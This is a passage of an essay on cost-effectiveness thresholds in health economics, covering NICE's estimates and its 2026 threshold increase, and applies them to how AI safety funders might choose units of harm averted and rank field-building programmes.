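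The threshold in this example is too high for the budget, because all five programmes pass but together they cost $80 million. A threshold between $5 million and $8 million per basis point would fit the budget. At a threshold of $7 million, each small programme has an INB of $4 million and B has an INB of −$5 million, so funding everything with a positive INB selects the right programmes.

Laska, Meisner and colleagues (1999), in *Ratio‐based and net benefit‐based approaches to health care resource allocation*, proved the general result that rules based on ratios and rules based on net benefit lead to the same best allocation, under a fixed budget or a fixed price, as long as the values of λ are consistent. The two kinds of rule fund the same programmes but can rank them differently. If the budget later shrinks, the funder should first cut the programme with the worst ratio, even if it has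 the largest INB.

A benefit-cost ratio depends on which costs go in the denominator. Suppose a policy grant costs the funder $2 million, produces benefits worth $10 million and imposes $4 million of compliance costs on AI companies. The ratio is 10/6, or about 1.7, if all the costs go in the denominator, and (10 − 4)/2 = 3 if the companies' costs are subtracted from the benefits instead. The net value is $4 million either way. Pannell Discussions argues that 3 is the right figure for ranking, because only the $2 million comes out of the funder's budget. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's guide to appraising spending, calculates its "return on public sector cost" the same way.

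HM Treasury is more cautious about rankings. In its guide, it tells officials not to use such measures to compare proposals with different objectives, and warns that a proposal with a low ratio may have large benefits that nobody can value in money. A safety funder avoids the first problem if all its programmes aim to reduce the same risk.

### Lists that mix programmes and versions

Most funders face both problems at once, because they have several independent programmes and more than one version of some of them. Pannell Discussions' *324. NPV versus BCR part 3* (2019) works through a case with two lakes, Antelope and Giraffe, and a budget of $300. The funder can choose at most one version for each lake. The last column of the table shows the benefit minus $1.50 for every dollar spent.

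| Version | Benefit | Cost | Benefit after charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antelope 1 | $180 | $40 | $120 |
| Antelope 2 | $360 | $100 | $210 |
| Antelope 3 | $400 | $200 | $100 |
| Giraffe 1 | $200 | $10 | $185 |
| Giraffe 2 | $400 | $60 | $310 |
| Giraffe 3 | $600 | $160 | $360 |
| Giraffe 4 | $800 | $310 | $335 |

Pannell Discussions uses integer programming, a method that searches combinations of whole projects, to find the best package, which is Antelope 2 with Giraffe 3 at a cost of $260. Using the last column to choose the best version for each lake separately gives the same package. Any charge between $1.33 and $2 would also give that package.

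No fixed ranking of the seven versions would work at every budget. Antelope 1 is in the best package for budgets of $50 to $59 and $100 to $159, but for budgets of $60 to $99 the best package is Giraffe 2 alone. The price method fails in that middle range because a charge low enough to select Giraffe 2 over Giraffe 1 also selects Antelope 1, and Giraffe 2 and Antelope 1 together cost $100, which is more than the budget. The five-project agency had the same problem when it could not split projects.

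For a longer list, the funder can treat each upgrade as a separate item. The evaluation programme appears twice, once as version A at $5 million per basis point and once as the upgrade from A to B at $10 million. The funder sorts these items together with its independent programmes and pays for the upgrade only after funding everything that costs less than $10 million per basis point. *Decision Making for Healthcare Resource Allocation* (Dakin and Gray, 2018) describes the equivalent rule for health care, in which each ICER is measured against the next best option that isn't dominated. The rule works only if options subject to extended dominance are removed first. If reflux strategy F stayed on the list, the step from F to B at $196 per week would come before the step from E to F at $350, so the health system would pay to upgrade from F before it had bought F.

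Economists still disagree about which figures to publish. Paulden (2020) argues in *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit* that reporting ICERs is unnecessary. O'Mahony would keep them alongside net benefit, because an analyst can calculate them without choosing a threshold and readers can then apply their own. He recalls reading American studies that declared treatments cost-effective at well over $100,000 per QALY, then finding that they used a threshold of $200,000. His argument is stronger in AI safety, where funders have no standard threshold. A reader who learns only that A has an INB of $30 million and B $60 million can't tell that the order reverses at thresholds below $10 million per basis point. Publishing the cost and effect of each version would let the reader work that out.

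## How health systems put a number on the threshold

The net benefit formula doesn't set the value of λ, so the American studies that O'Mahony recalled could use $200,000 per QALY. Economists have estimated λ in two ways. Some estimate willingness to pay, meaning how much other consumption people would give up for better health. Others estimate how much health existing patients lose when a health system moves money to a new treatment. Only the second method measures opportunity cost under a fixed budget.

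Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence…*, show why with a short piece of algebra. Write v for what people would pay for a QALY. A new treatment brings a gain worth vΔE, but the money it takes from other patients costs them ΔC/λ QALYs, and those QALYs are worth v each as well. The net value is

vΔE − vΔC/λ = v(ΔE − ΔC/λ)

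The bracket is the net benefit in QALYs from the previous section. Multiplying it by v changes its size but can't turn a loss into a gain.

Suppose patients lose one QALY for every £13,000 the National Health Service (NHS) withdraws from existing care, and people would pay £60,000 for a QALY. If the NHS withdrew £20,000 from existing care to fund a drug that adds one QALY, other patients would lose about 1.54 QALYs. Patients as a whole would be worse off by about 0.54 QALYs, however much people would pay for a QALY. What people would pay matters more when a government decides how large the health budget should be. If taxpayers supplied the £20,000 on top of the existing budget, no patient would lose treatment, and the QALY gained would be worth three times its cost.

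Most thresholds in common use have no clear basis in either kind of estimate. *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* lists £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in the UK, $50,000 in the United States, and one to three times national income per person in the World Health Organization's recommendation for low- and middle-income countries. None came from an assessment of opportunity cost. They seem to draw loosely on estimates of what people would pay to improve their own health.

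### From local spending to £12,936 per QALY

One way to find out what patients lose when a new drug arrives is to look at what managers cut. Claxton and colleagues describe an attempt to do this by Appleby and others, who interviewed the directors of public health at six local health authorities and sent questionnaires to hospital finance directors. The researchers easily found services that managers had introduced, stopped or postponed. But the managers had mostly decided on clinical grounds or overall cost, and had not used cost-effectiveness analysis for any of the marginal decisions. Many of the changes were reorganisations whose effect on health would have been very hard to isolate.

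Claxton and colleagues used statistics instead. At the time, 152 primary care trusts paid for nearly all health care in England, each out of a fixed annual budget. Their accounts divided spending into 23 categories, mostly groups of diseases such as cancers or respiratory problems. The researchers compared trusts to estimate how much spending in each category rises when a trust's total budget rises by 1%. For 11 categories with suitable data on deaths, they also estimated how much mortality falls when spending in that category rises by 1%.

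Simply comparing spending and deaths across areas would give the wrong answer, because areas with more illness tend to spend more, which can make spending look useless or even harmful. The researchers adjusted for each area's health needs and used instrumental variables, in this case socioeconomic characteristics that help predict an area's spending but should affect deaths only through that spending. Nobody can fully verify this assumption, and the researchers found that doubt about it added more uncertainty to their mortality estimates than ordinary statistical error did.

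*The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (Zamora and Towse, 2023) reconstructs the calculation for cancer, using figures from a later study by Lomas and colleagues. An extra £10 million was 0.01055% of the NHS budget in 2012/13. A 1% rise in the total budget raised cancer spending by 1.027%, and a 1% rise in cancer spending cut the years of life lost to cancer by 0.361%. Multiplying the three figures gives a fall of about 0.0039% in years of life lost. Applied to the total cancer burden of about 1.07 million QALYs, that is a gain of 42 QALYs. About £663,000 of the £10 million went to cancer care, so each QALY cost just under £16,000.

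That example already measures the burden in QALYs, but the trusts' records covered only deaths. Claxton and colleagues converted deaths to QALYs in three steps. The table gives their results for all 23 categories, based on spending in 2008 and deaths from 2008 to 2010.

| Measure of health | Gain per death averted | Cost per unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life-years | about 4.5 life-years | £25,214 |
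| Life-years adjusted for quality | about 3.8 QALYs | £30,270 |
| All QALYs, including better health during illness | about 15 QALYs | £12,936 |

In the first step, they assumed that a person whose death the NHS averts then faces the same risk of dying as anyone else of that age and sex. They also subtracted deaths that would have happened anyway. In the second step, they counted each extra year of life for less because people, especially older people, don't live those years in full health. This raises the cost per unit of health.

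The third step more than halves the figure. Much health care relieves illness without preventing death, and the NHS didn't routinely measure quality of life. Claxton and colleagues therefore assumed that if extra spending cuts the years of life lost to a disease by some percentage, it cuts the burden of living with the disease by the same percentage. They applied the average percentage to categories without a mortality estimate, such as mental health and dental problems. Those categories account for half of any change in spending.

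An analyst can use the final figure to estimate how much health other patients lose when the NHS takes on a new cost. Claxton and colleagues give the example of ranibizumab, a drug for an eye disease caused by diabetes. At its original price, it would have cost the NHS up to £80 million a year. At £12,936 per QALY, other patients would have lost 6,184 QALYs, partly through 411 additional deaths. About four fifths of the estimated loss, 4,987 QALYs, would have come from worse health during illness, and this part depends on the assumption in the third step.

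The estimated cost of a QALY varies widely by category: £1,998 in respiratory disease, £7,038 in circulatory disease, £16,997 in cancer and £2,969,208 in maternity and newborn care. Claxton and colleagues warn against treating these figures as thresholds. When the NHS approves a heart drug, only 7.6% of the money comes out of care for circulatory disease, and the rest comes out of other kinds of care. The relevant threshold for the drug is therefore still the overall figure of £12,936.

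### How firm the estimate is

Using a simulation, Claxton and colleagues estimated an 89% probability that the threshold is below £20,000 and a 97% probability that it is below £30,000. These probabilities account only for statistical error in the estimated responses to spending, not for structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the assumptions that connect those responses to QALYs. When the researchers changed two assumptions about how long the benefits of spending last, their threshold estimates ranged from £2,018 to £29,314, though they considered both ends extreme and not very plausible.

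Zamora and Towse focus on these assumptions. Towse and one of Claxton's co-authors were both at the Office of Health Economics, which receives funding from the drug industry's trade association. The table shows how much several alternative assumptions would change the threshold. The lower starting figure is the one from 2015, and £14,410 is the estimate for 2012/13 by Lomas and colleagues.

| Changed assumption | Original threshold | New threshold |
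| --- | --- | --- |
| Each death averted adds 2 years of life instead of about 4.5 | £12,936 | £29,314 |
| No scaling up of spending responses that don't add up to the whole budget change | £12,936 | £18,317 |
| Spending reduces the burden of illness by half as much as assumed | £14,410 | £22,497 |
| Spending on respiratory disease prevents deaths but does not relieve illness | £14,410 | £19,960 |
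| A different method for categories without mortality estimates | £14,410 | £15,985 |

The first row comes from a disagreement about time. Claxton and colleagues counted only the health effects that occur within a year of the spending, and called this cautious because much treatment keeps working for longer. They thought this roughly offset their optimistic assumption that people whose deaths the NHS averts return to normal life expectancy. Zamora and Towse reply that the one-year limit isn't cautious, because some of this year's health effects come from last year's spending and the statistical model attributes them to this year's. Without that offset, only the optimistic assumption remains, so they argue that the true threshold is above £12,936, though they don't claim that it is £29,314.

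They object to the third step because the NHS may be better at preventing deaths than at relieving illness, since it sets targets for deaths and rarely measures quality of life. They also cite an American estimate that health care can affect only about 10% of the burden of illness. Soares and colleagues provide some evidence against this objection. The experts they asked expected spending to reduce illness by a larger percentage than it reduces mortality, and expected the benefits to last for years. Zamora and Towse accept that benefits may last but say that an analyst who adds the future benefits of this year's spending should also subtract the present benefits of earlier spending. This seems right about the model, but it doesn't establish how large the correction should be.

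Later studies of the NHS mostly gave lower figures. Zamora and Towse list ranges of £5,000 to £15,000 from Lomas and colleagues (2019) and £5,000 to £10,000 from Martin and colleagues (2021), both for 2003/4 to 2012/13. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues see a remarkable convergence across methods and data. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these studies used different statistical models for mortality but the same assumptions for converting mortality into QALYs. An error in those assumptions would affect all of them.

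Even so, the critique doesn't support a threshold above £30,000. Zamora and Towse aim to show that plausible assumptions can put the estimate between £20,000 and £30,000. They get a much higher figure, £51,546, only by assuming that extra spending relieves no illness, and they reject that assumption.

NICE also has reasons to use a figure below the best estimate of the threshold. Claxton and colleagues consider a treatment that adds 2 QALYs for £40,000, which only just passes if the best estimate is £20,000 per QALY. If the true threshold is £10,000, spending the £40,000 on this treatment means other patients lose 4 QALYs, so approving it loses 2 QALYs overall. If the true threshold is £30,000, other patients lose only 1.33 QALYs, so rejecting the treatment forgoes a gain of 0.67. Overestimating the threshold by £10,000 here does three times as much damage as underestimating it by the same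 amount.

Trusts also respond differently depending on how short of money they are. The Department of Health used a formula to set each trust's target budget, and Claxton and colleagues analysed trusts above and below target separately. Changes in spending had larger effects on health in the trusts below target, which were more likely to be cutting services. New drugs usually force cuts, so the average across all trusts probably understates what patients lose, especially when a drug is expensive enough to put many trusts under pressure.

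The threshold also does not necessarily rise with the budget. Between 2007 and 2008, total spending grew by 2% in real terms, but the estimated threshold fell by 8%. In the earlier example of five projects, a larger budget could never lower the threshold because the list of projects stayed the same. In a real health system, the services also change. If they become more productive, patients lose more health for each pound withdrawn, which lowers the threshold. Claxton and colleagues caution that the estimates are too uncertain to make much of one year's change.

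The United States has no fixed national health budget, so an estimate of opportunity cost there needs a different account of who loses when spending rises. *A Health Opportunity Cost Threshold for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in the United States* (Vanness, Lomas and Ahn, 2021) assumes that insurers pass higher treatment costs on through premiums and that some customers then drop their insurance. In its simulation of people who buy their own insurance, an extra $10 million of spending led 1,860 people to give up coverage, which caused 5 deaths and the loss of 96 QALYs. This gives a threshold of about $104,000 per QALY, with a 95% uncertainty interval from $51,000 to $209,000. The American figure is much higher than the English one, but it is based on the harm from people losing insurance, while the English figure is based on the harm from shrinking public services.

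### NICE's range and the 2026 increase

NICE used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY long before anyone had estimated what the NHS gives up to fund new treatments. According to Vallejo-Torres and colleagues, the range emerged from deliberation in NICE's early years, partly because no such estimates existed. NICE's methods guidance had included it since 2004. In 2008 the House of Commons Health Committee complained that the range was not based on empirical research or directly related to the budget, and that it seemed higher than the threshold primary care trusts applied to treatments NICE hadn't assessed.

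NICE usually recommended a treatment that cost less than £20,000 per QALY unless the evidence was very uncertain. Between £20,000 and £30,000, its committees also considered how good the evidence was and whether QALYs missed some of the benefit. Above £30,000, the case on those points had to be particularly strong. NICE also made exceptions, first for treatments at the end of life and since 2022 for severe conditions. It uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 for treatments of very rare diseases.

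On 1 December 2025 the government announced that the standard range would rise to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY from April 2026. The Office of Health Economics' *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* calls this the first rise in 20 years. The new range now applies to medicines and other technologies in NICE's technology appraisals, including appraisals that were already under way.

The increase was part of a trade deal on medicines between the UK and the United States. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues report that it followed intense pressure from the US government, which had threatened retaliatory trade measures, and warnings from drug companies that they might withdraw investment from the UK. The researchers found no claim by the British government that the opportunity cost of NHS spending had risen.

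The government argues that the higher range will help both patients and industry. NICE (2025) expected it to allow three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines to be recommended each year, on top of about 70. Its chief executive said the new thresholds were meant to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy. In November 2026 the trade association for drug companies published early data on the change and concluded that access to new medicines had improved, according to *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026).

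Ministers also needed a new legal power, because NICE had until then set the standard threshold itself. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) argues that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments. Of the 203 people and organisations that responded to the government's consultation, 76% opposed dropping NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from a minister's direction. Many also worried about political interference. The government went ahead, saying NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to ministers.

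Claxton and colleagues had taken the opposite view a decade earlier, calling the size of the threshold "not a value judgment but an empirical question". The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A government can choose to spend more on new medicines, or to accept some loss of health in return for investment by drug companies, but it can't choose how much health other patients lose for each £1 million the NHS withdraws from their care. At Claxton's central estimate, other patients lose about 2.7 QALYs for each one provided by a drug that costs £35,000 per QALY. Even at £29,314, the highest of Claxton's figures, they lose 1.2.

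Vallejo-Torres and colleagues centre their criticism on this. They cite an estimate that the new drugs the NHS funded between 2000 and 2020 caused a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs under the old range, and point out that the government published no assessment of what patients would lose under the new one. The extra medicines are only part of the cost, because companies can also raise the prices of drugs that NICE would have approved anyway, up to the higher limit. The benefits to the economy remain uncertain. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues also ask why analysts should produce careful estimates if NICE compares them with a number that came out of trade negotiations.

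They reject the simpler argument that the range should have risen with inflation. An opportunity-cost threshold would rise at the rate of inflation only if the services that lose funding, and their patients' needs, stayed the same. The old range was never based on a measurement of what those services produce, so adjusting it for inflation would only have updated the original guess.

Parliament has taken up the complaint about the missing assessment. *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal* (Bone, 2026) reports that six committee chairs wrote to the public spending watchdog on 15 September 2026 to ask whether the deal offers value for money.

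### Which forgone alternative counts

So far the dispute has been about how to measure the health that other patients lose. Some economists doubt that one fixed number can represent that loss, and others think it is the wrong loss to measure.

Amiram Gafni and Stephen Birch make the first objection in *Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios (ICERs): The Silence of the Lambda* (2006). The right threshold, λ, depends on the budget, the available programmes and the size of the new one. They argue that agencies instead adopt an unrelated round number and approve any programme that costs less than that per QALY, so spending rises and nobody checks whether the population's health has improved. As a simpler alternative to mathematical programming, they propose naming a specific programme to cut. The cut must free enough money to pay for the new programme, and patients must lose less health from it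 than the new programme will add.

Suppose a new treatment costs £10 million and yields 600 QALYs, or about £16,700 per QALY, so it passes a threshold of £20,000. The hospital can pay for it by closing one of two services that each cost £10 million. If it closes a clinic that yields 800 QALYs, patients lose 200 QALYs overall. If it closes a service that yields 400, they gain 200. The treatment passes the threshold in both cases. Gafni and Birch's test distinguishes them and requires information about only two programmes, although passing it doesn't show that the new treatment is the best possible use of the money.

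Claxton's work partly answers this objection, because a threshold estimated from actual budgets is no longer arbitrary. But it is still an average over 152 trusts, and evidence from trusts below their target budgets suggests it is too high for the most expensive drugs. This is the kind of dependence on size that Gafni and Birch had in mind. Their own test is hard for a national body to apply. NICE doesn't choose what each local area will cut, and Appleby's interviews suggest that even the people who make the cuts often don't know how much health is lost as a result. A hospital or foundation that makes its own cuts could use the test more easily.

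The second objection comes from Brita Pekarsky, who developed a measure called the health shadow price in her 2012 doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide. Eckermann (2024), in *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria*, defends the measure and argues that the services that managers happen to cut may be a poor guide to the best alternative use of the money. In his view, a new treatment should have to do better than the health system could by moving the same money from its least productive services to its most productive ones.

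The calculation needs three costs per QALY:

- n is the cost per QALY of the best available expansion of an existing programme.
- d is the cost per QALY of the services that actually lose money when the system adopts something new.
- m is the cost per QALY of the least productive services the system now funds.

Suppose the system spends an amount I on a new treatment that costs B per QALY. Patients gain I/B QALYs from it and lose I/d from the services that shrink. With the best switch, they would gain I/n and lose I/m. The health shadow price is the value of B at which the two choices have the same net effect:

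I/B − I/d = I/n − I/m

Dividing by I and rearranging gives

B = 1/(1/n + 1/d − 1/m)

Eckermann illustrates this with n = $5,000, d = $20,000 and m = $1,000,000. With $1 million to spend, the best switch gains 200 QALYs and loses 1, for a net gain of 199. A new treatment would take 50 QALYs from the services that shrink, so it must produce 249 to match that net gain. That is $1,000,000/249, or about $4,016 per QALY. Eckermann's article gives $4,001.60 because it enters one divided by a million as 0.0000001 instead of 0.000001, a small error that doesn't affect the argument.

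Eckermann calculates a "health shadow price" for the UK using figures from a 2013 version of Claxton's research. One QALY costs £2,000 in the most cost-effective service that could be expanded, £12,713 in the services that actually lose money to new treatments, and £2.73 million in the least cost-effective service. Moving £1 million from the least cost-effective service to the most cost-effective one would gain 500 QALYs and lose less than one. Spending the £1 million on a new treatment would instead lose other patients about 79 QALYs, so the treatment would need to produce about 578 to make up for that loss and match the net gain from the switch. This gives a health shadow price of £1,729 per QALY, compared with £12,713 for the services that actually lose money.

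B is lower than n whenever the services that lose funding are more productive than the worst ones. In Eckermann's figures, a drug at £1,900 per QALY would be better value than the best available expansion but would still fail the £1,729 threshold, because the NHS would pay for it by cutting services that are better than its worst. If managers always cut the least productive services first, d would equal m and the threshold would be n. If money were already in its best use everywhere, all three costs would be equal, and B would equal the critical ratio from Weinstein and Zeckhauser's budget rule.

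Eckermann claims that no health system is near that point. Pekarsky describes a catch-22 in looking for a threshold there, because economists need an efficient system to find the price, and the system needs the price to become efficient. Eckermann adds that a threshold of d lets companies charge more for new drugs because the NHS uses its existing services poorly. This threshold also encourages research on patentable products at the expense of rehabilitation, community programmes and other services that no company backs.

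Mike Paulden, Christopher McCabe and Jonathan Karnon replied to Eckermann and Pekarsky in *Achieving Allocative Efficiency in Healthcare: Nice in Theory, Not So NICE in Practice?* (2014). They object on practical grounds that an agency like NICE decides whether the NHS should adopt a new treatment but can't carry out the ideal switch between existing services. The relevant loss for that decision is therefore the health that patients will actually give up. A threshold far below d would lead the agency to reject treatments that improve the population's health.

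On Eckermann's own figures, £1 million spent on a drug that costs £8,000 per QALY gains 125 QALYs and takes about 79 from other patients, a net gain of 46. At a threshold of £1,729 per QALY, NICE would reject the drug, and patients would lose those 46 QALYs unless someone then made a better change. The ideal switch would gain almost 500, but NICE's decision on the drug neither causes nor prevents it. The reply therefore seems right for a body with NICE's powers. Eckermann's best answer is that a strict threshold might push down drug prices and give companies and governments a reason to find out which existing services deserve expansion. His article offers no evidence on whether it would.

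The UK figure also has a weakness that isn't visible in the formula. Eckermann's £2,000 and £2.73 million closely match Claxton's estimates for respiratory disease and for maternity and newborn care. These are averages over large categories, so they don't identify particular services that the NHS could expand or close. Claxton and colleagues caution against reading them as proof of misallocation. Spending in one category may improve health recorded under another, and the NHS may value the health of mothers and babies more highly.

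The respiratory figure matters most, because n largely determines the result. About 96% of the QALYs in that category come from better health during illness, which the researchers inferred from mortality rather than observed. The circulatory figure is more reliable, since deaths account for about 69% of its QALYs. Replacing the respiratory figure with the £7,038 for circulatory disease, and using Claxton's 2015 estimates for the other two inputs, raises the health shadow price to about £4,600. That would still be far below NICE's range, but the size of the change shows that £1,729 is not a precise estimate.

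The strength of Paulden, McCabe and Karnon's reply depends on what the decision maker controls. A foundation that can end its weakest grants and expand its strongest can make the ideal switch itself, so it has less reason than NICE to compare a new proposal only with whatever would lose funding to make room for it. How a safety funder might estimate that comparison is a separate problem.

From the same English records of spending and deaths, an analyst can get £2.73 million per QALY by looking at the least productive care the NHS funds, £12,713 by looking at what trusts actually give up, or £1,729 by comparing a new drug with the best possible use of the money. A drug at £10,000 per QALY passes at the first two figures and fails at the third. Better data would reduce the error in each estimate, but analysts would still have to choose which one to use.

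## What to count as a unit of harm averted

NICE can judge an eye drug and a cancer drug against the same cost-effectiveness range because it measures the benefits of both in QALYs. Safety funders have no comparable agreed unit. Until a funder picks one, it can't fill in ΔE in the net benefit formula or state λ, because λ is a price per unit.

### What the method requires

The budget rule adds up benefits across projects, so it needs a unit of harm averted that can be added up. Some familiar measures, such as the percentage by which a risk falls, can't be. Suppose one programme halves a 2% risk of catastrophe and another halves a 0.2% risk of a separate, equally bad one. Each cuts its risk by 50%, but the sum of those percentages is meaningless. In basis points, the first programme averts 100 and the second averts 10, so together they avert 110, and the first does ten times as much good.

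The unit must also keep the same value at every level, because the net-benefit formula multiplies every unit by the same λ. If the unit is a reduction in the probability of catastrophe, a fall from 2% to 1.9% must be worth as much as a fall from 0.1% to zero. Each prevents an average of one catastrophe per thousand cases, though many people would pay more for the second, which removes the danger entirely. The condition is harder to accept for the size of a disaster. Counting deaths treats a disaster that kills 10 million people as exactly 10,000 times as bad as one that kills 1,000. A funder who expects the larger disaster to wreck governments and supply chains too has to count that damage separately or give each death in it a higher weight.

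Any harm the unit leaves out is valued at zero, so the unit must cover every harm being compared. Counting relief of illness as well as longer life more than halved Claxton's estimate of the cost of a QALY in England.

### Deaths, basis points, dollars and incidents

Expected deaths can be added up across very different programmes, but they leave out injuries, fraud and a government that uses AI to hold on to power without killing anyone. QALYs also account for injuries and the ages of the victims. Neither unit counts the people who would never be born after human extinction, and some funders consider that most of the loss.

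Basis points work well when every proposal addresses the same catastrophe. They don't measure whether a proposal prevents smaller harms or makes the catastrophe less severe. In the first section's example, the better emergency response averted 1,000 expected deaths but no basis points.

Measuring harm in dollars captures losses from fraud, cyberattacks and outages, which a count of deaths mostly misses. But including deaths requires putting a dollar value on a life. Losing $1,000 also hurts a poor family far more than a bank, yet both losses add the same amount to the total.

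Incidents are the easiest unit to observe, but counting them gives a misdirected email the same weight as a blackout. The count also depends on how hard people look for incidents, so a grant that improved monitoring could raise the count while reducing the harm.

These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose two programmes cost $5 million each. The first protects hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks and prevents 200 of them. Each attack would have cost $2 million, and half of them would have killed one patient each. The second programme lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points. The catastrophe would kill 10 million people and cost $5 trillion. For the QALY row, assume that each hospital death loses 5 QALYs and each catastrophe death loses 35.

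| Unit averted | Hospital programme | Catastrophe programme | Ranks first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | 200 | 0.00005 | Hospital |
| Money losses | $400 million | $250 million | Hospital |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 500 | Catastrophe |
| Expected QALYs lost | 500 | 17,500 | Catastrophe |
| Basis points of catastrophe | 0 | 0.5 | Catastrophe |

Willan's version of net benefit allows the funder to price deaths and money losses separately and add them. The two programmes tie if a life is worth $375,000. At $1 million per life, the hospital programme averts harm worth $500 million and the catastrophe programme $750 million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people instead of 10 million, cutting its probability by half a basis point averts 400,000 expected deaths, and the programmes tie at about $375 per life. The choice then depends almost entirely on whether the half-basis-point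 reduction is real, rather than on the value of a life, and estimates of such small changes vary enormously.

A funder with a mixed list of proposals would do better to publish expected deaths and financial losses in separate columns than to convert everything to one unit. Readers can then decide for themselves how to weigh deaths against money. Basis points are adequate if every proposal targets the same named catastrophe and none changes its severity.

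### Counting years of research

All these units require an estimate of a grant's effect on the world. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models of programmes that bring people into AI safety research. The modellers measured the programmes' benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), a unit closer to what a grant directly buys.

One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works today, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is research on making models resist inputs designed to fool them. The modellers use weights to convert every other kind of research year into QARYs. A professor counts as 10 scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that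 a particular input sets off, counts as 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

For each participant, the model multiplies the weights and adds up the result over 60 years:

QARYs = role × ability × ∫ (time spent × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* counts quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) and subtracts those the same person would have produced without the programme. Its first example is an invented programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starting in two years and continuing until year 60. Without the programme, their research would have had no relevance to safety, so there is nothing to subtract. Each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme yields 11.6, or 58 per $1 million.

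The table combines the results for students with those from *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). NeurIPS is a large machine learning conference.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
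| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One talented scientist for a year (hypothetical) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One talented PhD student for five years (hypothetical) | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

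In the model, the social is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas, a ten-day programme that also awarded scholarships. The modellers added their assumptions in stages, and the intermediate results show where the gap comes from.

| Factors included so far | Atlas, QARYs per $1 million | Social, QARYs per $1 million | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 34,000 | 2,300 |
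| Career prospects and roles | 39 | 77,000 | 2,000 |
| Ability and relevance of research | 340 | 394,000 | 1,200 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 4.7 | 29,000 | 6,200 |

Most of the gap exists before the model accounts for what anyone will work on. The first row implies about 300 people at the social, at $17 each, and about 110 Atlas students, at $80,000 each. The last row widens the gap because Atlas students start research much later, and the models discount research by 20% a year. At that rate, even an endless career starting today is worth no more than five years of research at today's value.

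### What the spread shows about scale

Atlas's budget would pay for more than 1,700 socials, but NeurIPS happens once a year and a limited number of researchers attend. The professional report acknowledges that socials scale much less well than workshops and prizes. Its figure of 29,000 is an average over the first $5,200, so it doesn't show what the next million dollars would buy.

Under Weinstein and Zeckhauser's rule, if the programmes are independent, a funder with $1 million should pay for the top four in the table, which together cost $230,200 and yield 553 QARYs. The rest of the money would go to hiring scientists at 170 QARYs per $1 million. The threshold is then about $6,000 per QARY, although the social's average cost is only $35. The summer course and Atlas both fail at that threshold, and would fail even if the social didn't exist.

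### What a research year leaves out

The social's score also depends on a large assumed effect per person. Its 150 QARYs, divided among 300 people, come to half a year of standard research each from a single event. The modellers assumed that attendance shifts each person's later research very slightly towards safety, and added up that shift over many years. Nobody measured the shift; the modellers asked practitioners what they believed, and recommended that future assessments compare participants' research records with those of a control group. The student report describes its assumptions as "first-pass guesses" and says the modellers hadn't discussed the Atlas figures with that programme's key organisers.

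Weights for relevance can change the results even more. The professional report considers a hypothetical prize much like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but with $15,000 less in awards and a topic weighted as 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, rather than 10 times. The estimate for this prize is 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 390 for the Trojan Detection Challenge. According to the report, two plausible views of relevance could produce results that differ by more than a factor of 1,000.

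The comparison with directly hiring a scientist depends on a weight for ability. The scientist in the table supposedly has ten times average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant, so one year counts as 100 QARYs before other adjustments and 84 after them. A commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* ran the published code, found an average ability of one and asked where the tenfold figure came from. The published 84 is consistent only with the tenfold figure. For a scientist of average ability, the estimate would be 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million, and the student group would look eight times better than hiring a scientist instead of slightly worse.

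QARYs add up across programmes, but they don't meet the other two conditions. The modellers justify the 20% discount by arguing that early researchers have more influence, because a field of three people gains more from a newcomer than a field of 300. If so, a research year is worth less as more people work on the topic, so the unit doesn't have the same value at every level. Coverage is a worse problem, because work by legislators, lobbyists and military leaders counts for nothing, so a funder can't use QARYs to compare policy work with research.

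Evaluators who count people face a similar difficulty at an earlier step, when they try to find out whom a programme changed. Arb Research surveyed former participants in AI Safety Camp, which introduces newcomers to safety research, and asked whether the camp had led them into the field. Arb's preferred estimate is that 7.9% became safety researchers because of the camp. If none of the people who didn't respond became researchers because of it, the figure is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. At the lower figure, each new researcher costs about five times as much.

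### From money to lower risk

A research grant reduces risk through a chain. Money produces output, such as papers, methods or trained people. An AI company or a government adopts some of it, and adoption makes harm less likely or less severe. Per dollar,

harm averted = output × share adopted × harm averted per unit adopted

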